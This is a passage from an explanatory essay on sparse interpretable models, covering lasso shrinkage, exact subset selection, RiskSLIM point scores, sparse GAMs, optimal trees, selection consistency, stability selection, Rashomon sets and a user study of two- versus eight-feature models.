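A penalty on the squared coefficient, known as a ridge penalty, would not remove the third feature, because squares cost almost nothing near zero.

The lasso therefore does two things at once: it drops the weak feature and also shrinks the strong ones. Exact selection only drops features.

| Method | Coefficients | Fit lost |
|---|---|---|
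| Least squares | 5, 2, 0.6 | 0 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 1$ | 4, 1, 0 | 1.18 |
| Best two features | 5, 2, 0 | 0.18 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 2$ | 3, 0, 0 | 4.18 |
| Best single feature | 5, 0, 0 | 2.18 |

Some shrinkage of the coefficients is useful when data are noisy, because least squares tends to overestimate their magnitude. But the lasso can only produce a very small model by increasing the penalty, which also shrinks the remaining coefficients further. This is why Rudin and colleagues warn that L1 penalties badly distort very sparse models.

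A modeller can undo the shrinkage by refitting the surviving features with ordinary least squares. In this example, that gives exactly the best two-feature model, since both methods keep the largest coefficients. When features are correlated, the lasso may keep a different set. Ustun and Rudin noted in 2014 that the lasso is guaranteed to match the best sparse model only under conditions that real data rarely meet. Even the best-fitting set may not contain the features that truly matter.

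### Why choosing the best few is hard

Correlation makes exact selection hard because the value of one feature depends on which others are in the model. For example, a patient's weight in pounds adds nothing to a model that already has it in kilograms. The computer must therefore compare whole sets of features. It can try all 142,506 ways to pick five features from 30, but there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to pick ten from 1,000. The problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the running time of every known exact method grows very quickly with the number of features.

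Exact methods get around this by ruling out many sets at once, a technique called branch and bound. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, give each feature a switch $z_j$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$\min_{\beta,\,z}\; L(\beta) + \lambda_2\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_j z_j \le k,\quad |\beta_j|\le M z_j,\quad z_j\in\{0,1\}$$

At most $k$ switches may be on, and a feature whose switch is off must have a coefficient of zero. $M$ caps the size of each coefficient, and the middle term is a mild ridge penalty. The search then goes as follows:

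1. Fix one switch, say by turning age off.
2. Let the remaining switches take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easy to solve, and its solution is at least as good as any real model without age.
3. Compare that optimistic value with the best real model found so far. If it is worse, discard every model without age. Otherwise, fix another switch and repeat.

Suppose the best five-feature model so far has a penalised loss of 0.30 and the optimistic value for models without age is 0.32. With 30 features to choose from, this comparison rules out all 118,755 five-feature sets that exclude age.

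When no branches remain, the computer has proved that its model is the best. If it stops early, it can still report an optimality gap, the distance between its best model and the most optimistic remaining bound. Ustun and Rudin (2016) point out in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* that a modeller with a poor risk score and a proof that it is optimal knows that the constraints are too strict. Without the proof, the modeller can't tell whether to relax the constraints or search harder.

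Liu and Lodi also adapted the search to list every set of features that does nearly as well as the best. They only had to change the discarding rule so that the search keeps any branch whose bound is within a chosen tolerance.

### Scores with whole-number points

A point score needs whole numbers as well as few terms. Ustun and Rudin state the problem as

$$\min_{c}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + C_0\lVert c\rVert_0, \qquad s_i = c_0+\sum_j c_j x_{ij},\qquad c_j\in\{-5,\dots,5\}$$

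Here $s_i$ is patient $i$'s score, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient has the disease and −1 if not. The first part, the logistic loss, is small when sick patients have high scores and healthy ones have low scores. $C_0$ is the penalty for each term. They fitted their earlier sleep apnea score by minimising the error rate, which suits a single yes-or-no decision. The logistic loss suits a score that must give a probability, here $1/(1+e^{-s_i})$.

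Users can add further rules, such as allowing at most three age thresholds or requiring any model that includes the indicator for men to include hypertension too. Without such rules, 30 features with eleven possible values each allow about $10^{31}$ scores.

Most developers of scores have avoided this search by fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding the coefficients. Rudin and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong:

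$$[5.3,\ 6.1,\ 0.31,\ 0.30,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.24,\ \dots,\ 0.05]\;\rightarrow\;[5,\ 6,\ 0,\ 0,\ \dots,\ 0]$$

Rounding keeps two features and drops the rest. Each discarded coefficient is small, but together they may matter a lot. The five largest of them add up to 1.35, so if they belong to yes-or-no features and a patient has all five, rounding divides that patient's odds by $e^{1.35}$, or nearly four. Multiplying the coefficients by ten before rounding would preserve the small ones, but the points would then include 53 and 61, and hardly any terms would drop out.

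Ustun and Rudin use a more careful method that rounds one coefficient at a time. At each step, it tries rounding each remaining coefficient up and down, then keeps the one change that gives the best objective. Later choices can therefore compensate for earlier ones. For example, after rounding several small coefficients down to 0, the method may round the next one up to 1. Once every coefficient is a whole number, a second procedure changes one coefficient at a time until no single change improves the objective. The result can still fall short of the optimum, because further improvement might require changing two coefficients together.

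For an exact solution they built RiskSLIM, which combines branch and bound with cutting planes. The logistic loss is shaped like a bowl, so a flat plane that touches it at one point lies below it everywhere else:

$$L(c)\;\ge\;L(c^t)+\nabla L(c^t)\cdot(c-c^t)$$

Several such planes form a faceted bowl that never overestimates the loss. The computer reads the patient data only to compute a new plane. The rest of the search uses only the planes, so extra patients add little work.

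In a standard cutting-plane method, the computer finds the best whole-number score for the current planes, adds a plane at that point and repeats. Each round requires a hard search, which gets harder with every added plane. On an artificial dataset with 20 features and 50,000 cases, this method stalled in round 86, and its best score after six hours was poor.

RiskSLIM instead runs a single search and adds planes as it goes. For each region of possible scores, it minimises the faceted bowl plus the price of the terms, with fractional points allowed. What it does next depends on the solution:

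- If the minimum is no better than the best score found so far, it discards the region.
- If some points are fractional, such as 2.4 for hypertension, it splits the region into scores with at most 2 points for hypertension and scores with at least 3.
- If all the points are whole, it computes the true loss there and adds a plane.

On the same data, RiskSLIM came within 10% of the best possible objective in 9 minutes and found the optimal score in 234 minutes. It spent the rest of the six hours narrowing the gap. Ustun and Rudin also use their rounding methods inside the search, because finding a good score early lets the computer discard more regions.

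### Additive models with few, simple curves

In a GAM, a modeller can limit the number of curves and the shape of each curve in the same objective:

$$\min_{f_1,\dots,f_p}\; L(f) + \lambda_1\sum_j \sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i f_j(x_{ij})^2} + \lambda_2\sum_j J(f_j)$$

The first penalty measures the typical height of each curve. Because of the square root, this penalty rises from zero at a steady rate as the curve grows, like the L1 penalty on a single coefficient. A curve that improves the fit too little is therefore removed entirely, which leaves the reader one fewer chart to read. The second penalty, $J$, limits the flexibility of the remaining curves. It can be the roughness measure or a fused penalty, which for a step function is the total size of its jumps, $\sum_k|c_{jk}|$. A fused penalty sets small jumps to zero, so neighbouring steps merge into one flat stretch.

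These two choices of $J$ treat a sudden jump differently. Suppose that the true risk rises by 1 at age 65 and is flat on either side. A step function could show this as one jump of 1, or spread it over ten jumps of 0.1. The roughness, measured by squared differences between neighbouring jumps, is 2 for the single jump and 0.02 for the gradual rise, so a roughness penalty strongly favours the gradual rise. The fitted curve then starts rising too early and finishes too late, so it overstates the risk for people just under 65 and understates it for people just over.

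A fused penalty is 1 for both versions, so the choice between them depends only on how well they fit the data, and the jump stays where it is. But the jump shrinks, for the same reason that the lasso shrinks coefficients. With 100 people on each side and a penalty weight of 10 per unit of jump, the fitted levels are 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1.

Blurring a jump can reduce accuracy and hide something an auditor would want to know about. A jump at a round age often comes from a rule or habit, such as retirement or benefit eligibility. Rudin and colleagues suggest combining a smooth rising curve with a separate jump at retirement age, but in 2021 modellers still had to design such combinations by hand.

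Many popular GAMs come from boosting, which builds each curve out of many small corrections. Boosting tends to be accurate but doesn't naturally produce sparse models. An explainable boosting machine, a widely used GAM of this kind, visits every feature in turn and so ends up with at least one curve for each. Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, thin such a model after fitting it. They treat the output of each fitted curve as a new feature and run the lasso on those:

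$$\min_{\beta\ge0}\;\sum_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j f_j(x_{ij})\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j\beta_j$$

A curve with $\beta_j=0$ drops out. The weights can't be negative, since a negative weight would turn a curve upside down.

They tried this on records of 1,822 patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, to predict how fast each patient would decline. The full model had one curve for each of 369 features and ten heat maps for pairs of features, for a total of 379 terms. The lasso kept 19 of them, with little change in test error.

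That is a 95% reduction, but the remaining terms are less simple than one would expect from their number. The procedure kept all ten heat maps, each of which pairs time since onset with a different feature, but removed the separate curve for time since onset. Anyone who wants to know how time since onset affects the prediction must therefore read all ten heat maps together. The procedure also does not reduce the flexibility of the curves, because it rescales each one without simplifying its shape.

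Missing data create another problem for additive models. Modellers often fill each gap with an estimate based on the patient's other features. But if they estimate blood pressure from age and weight, the model's blood pressure curve becomes partly a function of age and weight, and the reader can no longer interpret each chart separately. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2024) presents M-GAM, a model that leaves the gaps unfilled. It has a term that indicates when a value is missing and further terms that adjust the other curves when it is. For example, the age curve may get steeper for patients without a blood pressure reading.

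This creates a huge number of candidate terms. A dataset with 23 features, one threshold each and a single reason for missing values would have 552. M-GAM keeps the number down with an L0 penalty on every jump, indicator and adjustment:

$$\min_\gamma\;\frac1n\sum_i e^{-y_i(\gamma^\top \bar x_i+\gamma_0)}+\lambda_0\lVert\gamma\rVert_0$$

The vector $\bar x_i$ lists all the candidate terms for case $i$. Since the penalty counts jumps, it limits both the number of curves and their flexibility. However, a tenth jump in an existing curve adds as much to the penalty as the first jump in a new one. McTavish and colleagues see this as a weakness and suggest a smaller penalty for adjusting features that the model already uses.

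They also warn that the meaning of a missing value can change. If doctors skip a test for patients who seem healthy, a missing result predicts good health until the hospital starts testing everyone. In M-GAM, a reviewer can at least see the outdated term.

### Trees with few leaves

For decision trees, the standard objective charges for leaves:

$$\min_{\text{trees}}\;\text{error rate}+C\times\text{number of leaves}$$

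Since the 1980s, most software has built trees greedily. CART, the best-known greedy method, picks the question that best separates the cases, then does the same within each resulting group without replacing earlier questions, even bad ones. It prunes the tree at the end.

Rudin and colleagues illustrate the cost with Monk 2, an artificial dataset in which each case has six attributes. The right answer is yes if exactly two of the six take their first listed value. No single question reveals much about this, so a greedy method has little to guide its first choices. GOSDT, a program that minimises the objective exactly, found a smaller and more accurate tree:

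| Method | Leaves | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 16 | 75.74% | 69.44% |
| GOSDT | 9 | 81.07% | 73.15% |

CART's tree had more leaves than GOSDT's and was less accurate, so the extra leaves gave no benefit that a better search could not have provided. The gain was modest, since GOSDT got only 16 more of the 432 test cases right than CART did. Always answering no would have scored 67.1%, and neither tree came close to the underlying rule.

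GOSDT uses branch and bound, and it takes advantage of the structure of trees in two ways. Once a question has split the cases into two groups, the computer can find the best subtree for each group separately. And since different orders of questions often lead to the same group, it can store the best subtree for that group and reuse it. The leaf penalty also gives a simple bound. If $C$ is 0.01 and the mistakes in one leaf amount to 0.8% of all cases, splitting that leaf can't improve the tree's overall score, because even a perfect split would reduce the error by 0.008 and increase the penalty by at least 0.01.

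On other data the benefit of an exact search is usually small. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which optimal trees beat greedy ones by 1 to 2 percentage points on average, and by as much as 10 on some datasets. It also reports that greedy choices are most harmful near the root. Close to the leaves, few cases and few questions remain, so a greedy choice is nearly as good as the best one.

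SPLIT searches exhaustively for the first few questions in a decision tree and assumes greedy choices below them. It can then replace the greedy lower parts with optimal subtrees. Its developers report that it runs more than 100 times faster than earlier exact methods with a negligible loss of performance. Unlike those methods, SPLIT can't prove that no better tree exists, but its tree does at least as well on the training objective as a greedy tree built under the same constraints.

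### How large a problem exact methods can solve

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues estimated that the best methods for fitting whole-number scores could handle thousands of cases and tens of features within an hour. They considered this slow, since a doctor may want to change the constraints and rerun the program several times. Fitting optimal trees at a similar scale took about ten minutes. By 2025, exact tree methods had not moved far beyond this. Babbar and colleagues describe them as suited to shallow trees and tens of features, and as struggling with hundreds of features.

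Numerical features make these limits more restrictive than they appear, because a tree program that needs yes-or-no questions may turn age into "over 30", "over 31" and so on, so that one feature becomes dozens. Using fewer thresholds speeds up the search, but the best tree for those thresholds may not be the best for the original data.

Linear and logistic models with a cap on the number of features have advanced much further. Computing the optimistic bounds used to take most of the effort, and Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, found a faster way to do it. In a follow-up, *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods* (2026), the same three researchers report proofs of optimality on large problems that two commercial solvers, Gurobi and MOSEK, could not finish in time. Liu and Lodi then processed many branches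 at once on graphics chips. These are some of their times to find and prove the best model:

| Data | Cases | Features | Features kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery, logistic | 2,300 | 89,989 | 5 | 34 seconds |
| Drug discovery, logistic | 2,300 | 89,989 | 45 | 37 minutes |
| Bank customers, linear | 4,459 | 4,735 | 10 | 52 seconds |
| Artificial, logistic | about 16,000 | about 16,000 | 10 | 101 seconds |
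| Artificial, logistic | 500 | 500 | 10 | 72 minutes |

The smallest problem took the longest and required 3.76 million branches. It had only 500 cases and its features were highly correlated. Many sets of features therefore probably fitted about equally well, so the computer could discard few of them early. The number of features alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

Proving optimality can also take much of the solving time. On the drug data with 45 features, Gurobi had not finished after three hours, but its optimality gap was down to 0.17%, so a modeller who only wanted a good model could have stopped there.

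These results do not apply to point scores, whose coefficients must be whole numbers. Liu and Lodi's coefficients can take any value up to a cap, and requiring whole numbers makes the search harder.

### What accuracy very small models lose

Greenwell and colleagues also removed terms from a model that predicts which customers hold caravan insurance, and reported how its accuracy fell. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random policyholder above a random non-holder. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

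| Terms | AUC |
|---|---|
| 95 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.66 |

Removing 83 terms worsened the score by about 0.03, and removing the next eleven worsened it by more than twice as much. The 12-term model's top 800 predictions even included slightly more policyholders, 134 against 131. However, the researchers acknowledge that they used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty, which makes the thinned model look better than it should.

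Shrinkage made the smallest model look worse than it had to. The lasso kept the same single term at five successive penalty strengths, and the AUC was identical each time, since rescaling one term doesn't change how it ranks customers. But the deviance, which measures error in the predicted probabilities, fell from 0.455 to 0.444 as the penalty weakened and the coefficient grew. With no terms it was 0.459, so the term reduced the deviance less than a third as much at the strongest of the five penalties as at the weakest.

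Small models aren't always less accurate. On a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, an M-GAM with 20 nonzero coefficients was more accurate than several denser models. But McTavish and colleagues gave the M-GAM information about which values were missing, while most of the denser models used filled-in values. The result may therefore be due more to the handling of missing data than to sparsity.

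## What theory says about whether the chosen terms can be trusted

A small model can predict well and still contain the wrong terms. The apnea score, for example, gives 4 points for hypertension and none for snoring. A doctor may read the table of points as a list of what matters in sleep apnea, and that list could be wrong even though the table shows exactly how the score is calculated.

A formula with 500 coefficients describes a linear model as exactly as a short one does, but takes longer to read. The terms of a sparse model therefore deserve extra trust only if sparse methods tend to select the right features. To study this, statisticians assume that the outcome is a linear function of a few features plus noise, then check whether a fitting method finds those features. This assumption favors sparse methods, since real outcomes may depend slightly on hundreds of features, but the methods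 can select the wrong features even when it holds.

### An irrelevant feature that the lasso keeps

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso finds the right features. Call a feature relevant if its true coefficient is not zero. Their condition is

$$\left|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\operatorname{sign}(\beta_{(1)})\right| < 1$$

Here $C_{11}$ contains the correlations among the relevant features, and $C_{21}$ the correlations between each irrelevant feature and the relevant ones. The last factor has an entry of +1 for each relevant feature that raises the outcome and −1 for each that lowers it. One can check the condition for an irrelevant feature by using regression to predict it from the relevant ones, reversing the sign of the coefficient for any relevant feature that lowers the outcome, and adding up the coefficients. The sum must lie between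 −1 and 1. Zhao and Yu named this the irrepresentable condition because it fails when the relevant features represent an irrelevant one too well.

Suppose that exam scores depend on hours of study and prior knowledge, which are uncorrelated, and that each adds 2 marks per standard deviation. Confidence before the exam has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them but no effect of its own. The sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. With unlimited data and all features on a common scale, the lasso would give these coefficients:

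| Penalty $\lambda$ | Study | Prior knowledge | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 0.07 |
| True effects | 2 | 2 | 0 |

At the strongest penalty, the model consists entirely of confidence, the one feature that has no effect. As the penalty weakens, confidence's coefficient first grows and then shrinks, but no penalty, however weak, leaves only the two real influences in the model. The lasso stops raising a coefficient when a further small increase would improve the fit by only as much as it adds to the penalty, which is $\lambda$ per unit. If the model contained only study and prior knowledge, raising either coefficient further would therefore still improve the fit by $\lambda$ per unit. Confidence shares 0.6 of each of these gains, so raising its coefficient from zero would improve the fit by $1.2\lambda$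 per unit and add only $\lambda$ to the penalty. The lasso therefore includes confidence, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

Suppose instead that the outcome is improvement since the last exam, and that study raises it by 2 while prior knowledge lowers it by 2, because students who already know a lot have less room to improve. The two gains now cancel (0.6 − 0.6 = 0), so the lasso leaves confidence out, even though the features and their correlations are the same as before. Zhao and Yu simulated a similar case with 1,000 records and correlations of two thirds. The lasso picked the irrelevant feature first and never dropped it when both effects were positive, but it found the right two features when the effects had opposite signs.

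In a finite sample, noise sometimes cancels the irrelevant feature's advantage. But Zhao and Yu proved that if the condition fails, the probability of finding the right features with the right signs doesn't approach 1 as the data grow, even if someone picks the best penalty for each dataset with hindsight. For the exam scores, their proof implies that this probability can't exceed one half in large samples.

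It is hard to say how often real data meet the condition. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices for 32 features and found that 83% met it with four relevant features, 22% with eight and 1.3% with sixteen. With 256 features, of which 64 were relevant, none of the 1,000 matrices met it. These matrices may not resemble hospital records, though, and the pattern of correlations matters more than their size. If study and prior knowledge also had a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the sum would fall to 0.75 and the lasso could succeed. A modeller who doesn't know the pattern can be sure the condition holds only if all the correlations are very small, below about 0.11 for five relevant features.

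An auditor can't check the condition directly, because doing so requires knowing which features are relevant. Even when the condition holds, it protects only against including irrelevant features. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) notes that the method can still miss a relevant feature unless that feature's effect is larger than some minimum.

### How much of the problem is the lasso's own

Zhao and Yu attribute the lasso's selection errors to excessive shrinkage. The lasso underestimates the real effects, and a correlated feature makes up part of the difference. Methods that compare all subsets of features and penalise each term, without shrinking coefficients, find the right set given enough data. Other fixes need less computation. According to *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012), one can drop the small coefficients and refit, or use the adaptive lasso,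 which penalises features less if an earlier fit gave them large coefficients. Both often improve the selection under much weaker conditions.

So a wrong term in a lasso model is not in itself an argument against sparsity. But an exact search can also pick a wrong term when the cap allows fewer features than actually matter. If a school wants a one-feature model of exam scores, an optimal solver with unlimited data would pick confidence, the irrelevant feature, and prove that no other single feature does better. Confidence accounts for 72% of the predictable variation, while study and prior knowledge account for 50% each. A modeller who caps a score at five terms because doctors like short scores runs the same risk if more than five features matter.

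Dense models make the same mistake. A ridge penalty of comparable strength would give confidence a coefficient of 0.73 and the two real influences 0.78 each. But a reader is much more likely to assume a term is important when it is one of five than when it is one of 500.

### Why a sparse algorithm can't be stable in the worst case

*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) proves a theorem that seems to rule out sparse methods that choose the same terms each time, even imperfect ones. It concludes that sparsity and stability are "fundamentally at odds with each other". The meaning of this conclusion depends heavily on the paper's definitions of the two words, which Xu's doctoral thesis, *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2009), gives in full.

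Stability here means uniform stability. Fit a model to a dataset $S$ of $n$ cases, delete any one case $i$ and fit again. The algorithm has a stability bound of $\tau_n$ if the error on any new case $z$ changes by at most that much:

$$\left|\,\ell(f_S,z)-\ell(f_{S\setminus i},z)\,\right|\le \tau_n \quad\text{for every } S,\ i \text{ and } z$$

A good bound shrinks as the dataset grows. For ridge regression it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. An algorithm counts as sparse if, whenever two features are identical in the data, at least one of its best solutions uses at most one of them. Xu shows that the lasso and exact L0 selection both qualify. L0 selection qualifies because merging two identical features into one gives the same predictions with one fewer term.

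According to the theorem, under some symmetry assumptions, the bound for any such algorithm is at least a fixed positive amount. That amount is the worst error the algorithm can make on a case whose outcome is zero, when an adversary picks the training data and only half the features are available.

The proof relies on duplicated features. Suppose a clinic measures blood pressure with two devices that agree exactly for 1,000 patients, and a sparse model adds 2 units of risk for every point above average. The model can use either device, since both fit equally well. Now add a patient whose outcome is 0, for whom device A reads 0 above average and device B reads 30. With this patient in the data, a model that uses device A is among the best, and it correctly predicts 0 for the patient. Without the patient, a model that uses device B is among the best, and it predicts 60. Deleting one case out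 of 1,001 has changed the error on that patient from 0 to 60. Adding a million more patients would not prevent this as long as the devices agreed on all of them.

A ridge model with a light penalty would split the weight between the devices. Given enough patients, it would predict about 30 with or without the extra case, so its prediction would be stable but wrong by 30.

For anyone deciding whether to trust a short table of points, the theorem has several gaps:

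- It concerns the worst dataset imaginable. It gives no estimate of how often two hospitals with ordinary records would get different models.
- It measures changes in prediction error, not in the list of terms. The terms do change in the proof, but a model can also swap one feature for a near-copy and leave almost every prediction the same. A doctor who reads the terms would notice the swap, although uniform stability would hardly register it.
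- A model with 1,000 terms is sparse by this definition if its algorithm discards duplicates. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a five-term model is less stable than a fifty-term one.

A method that is unstable in this way can still predict well. The same three researchers proved in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) that the lasso's error approaches that of the best linear model as data accumulate, if the penalty shrinks at a suitable rate. Xu's thesis leaves open whether some other useful notion of stability is compatible with sparsity.

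It also describes a way to stabilise any algorithm by fitting it to many small random subsets of the data and averaging the results. But the average includes every feature the algorithm selected on any subset, so it usually isn't sparse.

### Keeping only the terms that recur

One can use the same subsets to count terms instead of averaging models. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, propose the following procedure:

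1. Draw half of the cases at random and run the lasso, or any other selection method, on them.
2. Record which features it selects.
3. Repeat about 100 times.
4. Keep the features selected in at least a fraction $\pi$ of the runs, such as 90%.

The procedure comes with a guarantee about the expected number of irrelevant features that it keeps, $E(V)$:

$$E(V)\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

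Here $p$ is the number of features, and $q$ is the average number selected in one run. With 1,000 features, a cutoff of 90% and five selections per run, the bound is 0.03, so nearly every such list would be free of irrelevant features. With 33 features, as in the apnea data, the bound is 0.95. The final list could have at most five features, so a guarantee that, on average, at most about one is irrelevant is weak. The bound is most useful for problems with a huge number of candidate features, such as genes.

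Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the method on 115 samples of a bacterium, with the activity of 4,088 genes as features and vitamin B2 production as the outcome. They left six promising genes alone and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across samples, so that any link between those genes and the outcome was accidental. An ordinary lasso, with its penalty tuned for prediction, selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by how often the lasso selected them, the top four were all unshuffled. This is an improvement, but shuffling also removed all but chance correlations between the shuffled genes and the other six. The test therefore left out the case in which the lasso is most likely to select the wrong features, when irrelevant features are correlated with relevant ones.

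The guarantee has the same weakness. It assumes that every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be selected, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit is "perhaps stronger than one would wish". In the exam example, confidence breaks this assumption. For most penalty values, the lasso would select it in nearly every half-sample, so stability selection would keep it. Resampling exposes errors caused by accidents of the sample, but this error is systematic. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) points out that stability selection succeeds only if it ranks the features well, and here it would rank confidence at or near the top.

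*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) draws the subsamples in pairs that share no cases, and its error bounds don't need this assumption, according to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022). However, the bounds only limit how many of the kept features are ones the underlying method would seldom select. Confidence doesn't count as an error here, because the lasso selects it all the time.

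Meinshausen and Bühlmann address systematic errors by randomising the penalties as well as the cases. In each run, some features get larger penalties than others at random. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each of the three exam features has its normal penalty or double. Confidence stays out of the model only if its own penalty is doubled and at most one of the others is, which happens in three of the eight combinations. With plenty of data and a small base penalty, study and prior knowledge appear in every run and confidence in about 62%, so a 90% cutoff removes confidence but a 60% cutoff would not. In the gene experiment, randomising the penalties put all six genuine genes ahead of every shuffled one.

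Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, with high probability, this version selects every feature with a large enough effect and no irrelevant ones, even where the irrepresentable condition fails. The proof still requires that no small group of features be close to redundant, and the two blood pressure devices would violate this requirement. If each device appeared in half the runs, a 90% cutoff would reject both, and the model would omit blood pressure however much it mattered. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest also counting how often at least one member of a related group appears, which fixes the problem if someone knows the groups.

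### Many good models

When two features can substitute for each other, more than one model can be good. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose accuracy is close to the best. It is named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. This set is often large, and researchers have drawn both hopeful and discouraging conclusions from its size.

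Semenova, Rudin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, make the hopeful argument that if very many models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple. For example, if a coefficient can lie anywhere from 2.3 to 6.8 without a noticeable loss of accuracy, a modeller can round it to 3, 4, 5 or 6. A narrower range may contain no whole numbers, as with 2.3 to 2.6.

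*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) summarises the general proof, which has the same structure. The proof assumes that every complex model has a simple model within a distance $\delta$. It then fits as many non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ as possible inside the Rashomon set. Each ball contains a simple model, which is accurate because the whole ball lies inside the set, so there are at least as many accurate simple models as balls.

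*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noise in the world makes the set large, and concludes that when the set is large, there is generally no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. If so, simple models should do well at noisy tasks such as predicting reoffending.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every complex model has a simple neighbour. This is plainly true if simple means rounded to a whole number, but much less obvious if it means having five terms out of a hundred. If $\delta$ must be large before every model has a five-term neighbour, the set of accurate models may not have room for even one ball of radius $\delta$. Semenova and colleagues claim only that a large set "provides evidence in advance that such a search may be fruitful". A large set is therefore a good reason to look for an accurate sparse model, but it doesn't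 guarantee that one exists at the size a doctor wants.

Unfortunately, a large set is also likely to contain many sparse models that disagree about which features matter. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) gives a small example. Features 1 and 2 are near-copies, as are 3 and 4, and the outcome depends on one from each pair. Four different two-feature models then work equally well. The number of equivalent models grows quickly with the number of terms. If each term of a five-term score has two equally good stand-ins, there are 3⁵ = 243 equally good scores, and an optimiser that returns one of them has in effect picked it at random.

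These conclusions are compatible, because one is about prediction and the other is about what the terms mean. A hospital that only wants a short, accurate score can use any of the 243 models. It can pick the one whose inputs are cheapest to collect or whose terms doctors find most sensible, an advantage that Semenova and colleagues emphasise. But a researcher who wants to know which risk factors matter learns little from any one of them. Having so many models to choose from also creates a problem for auditors, because a lender could search the set for the one whose terms look least suspicious.

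The obvious response is to report the alternatives. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* recommends giving several stable models and stating which features can replace each other. This is becoming practical for linear models because the search by Liu and Lodi can list every near-best set of features. A similar list for the apnea score could help the specialist who wondered why snoring was missing. If some scores that replaced another row with snoring did just as well, she would know that the choice to leave snoring out was nearly arbitrary.

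Finding a feature in every near-best model is better evidence than finding it in a single model, but it shows only that models of that kind and size need the feature to perform well. If models were limited to one term, for example, every near-best model of the exam scores would use only confidence.

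## Experiments with people

If a school used a model that predicted exam scores from confidence alone, a teacher might object at once or might never think about it. Researchers can't tell which from theory, so they have to give people models of different sizes and watch what they do with them. Most such experiments test whether people can predict a model's output, and only a few test whether people notice that it is wrong.

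### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues paid 3,800 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. They ran four experiments and preregistered their hypotheses.

Nearly everyone had the help of a linear model. For some people it used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area in square feet, and for others it used eight. Some people could see the coefficients, while others saw only the prediction. The two-feature model was

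$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

so an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet came to \$1,015,000. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception among the test cases. Everyone also saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Differences in people's answers therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, and not from how good it was.

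In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. One group worked without a model. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people in the first.

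The table shows the main results in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ. The figures are approximate because they were converted from the paper's test statistics.

| Measure | Groups compared | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | Two visible features against the other three groups | 0.9 lower | 1.0 lower |
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | Eight visible features against the other three groups | 0.6 higher | 0.7 higher |
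| Error in estimating the price | Eight visible features against the other three groups | 0.2 higher | 0.5 higher |
| Distance from the model's prediction, typical apartments | Two visible features against eight hidden ones | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Distance from the model's prediction, three-bathroom apartment | Visible against hidden coefficients | 0.2 lower | 0.3 lower |

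Sparsity clearly helped people simulate the model. The fairest comparison is between the two groups who saw coefficients, which differed by about 1.1 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.2 in the second, a large gap for this kind of experiment. People who saw eight coefficients did even worse than people who saw none. Perhaps they tried to do the arithmetic and got confused, while the others guessed from the examples they had practised on.

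People also learned the short formula. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-feature model's coefficients gave initial estimates closer to its prediction than others did, even before seeing that prediction.

But simulating the model better did not help people use it better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected that on typical apartments, where following the model was wise, people would stay closer to the predictions of the visible two-feature model than to those of the hidden eight-feature one. They found no significant difference in either experiment (p = 0.5 and p = 0.63). On average, people would have done better to copy the model's prediction than to adjust it.

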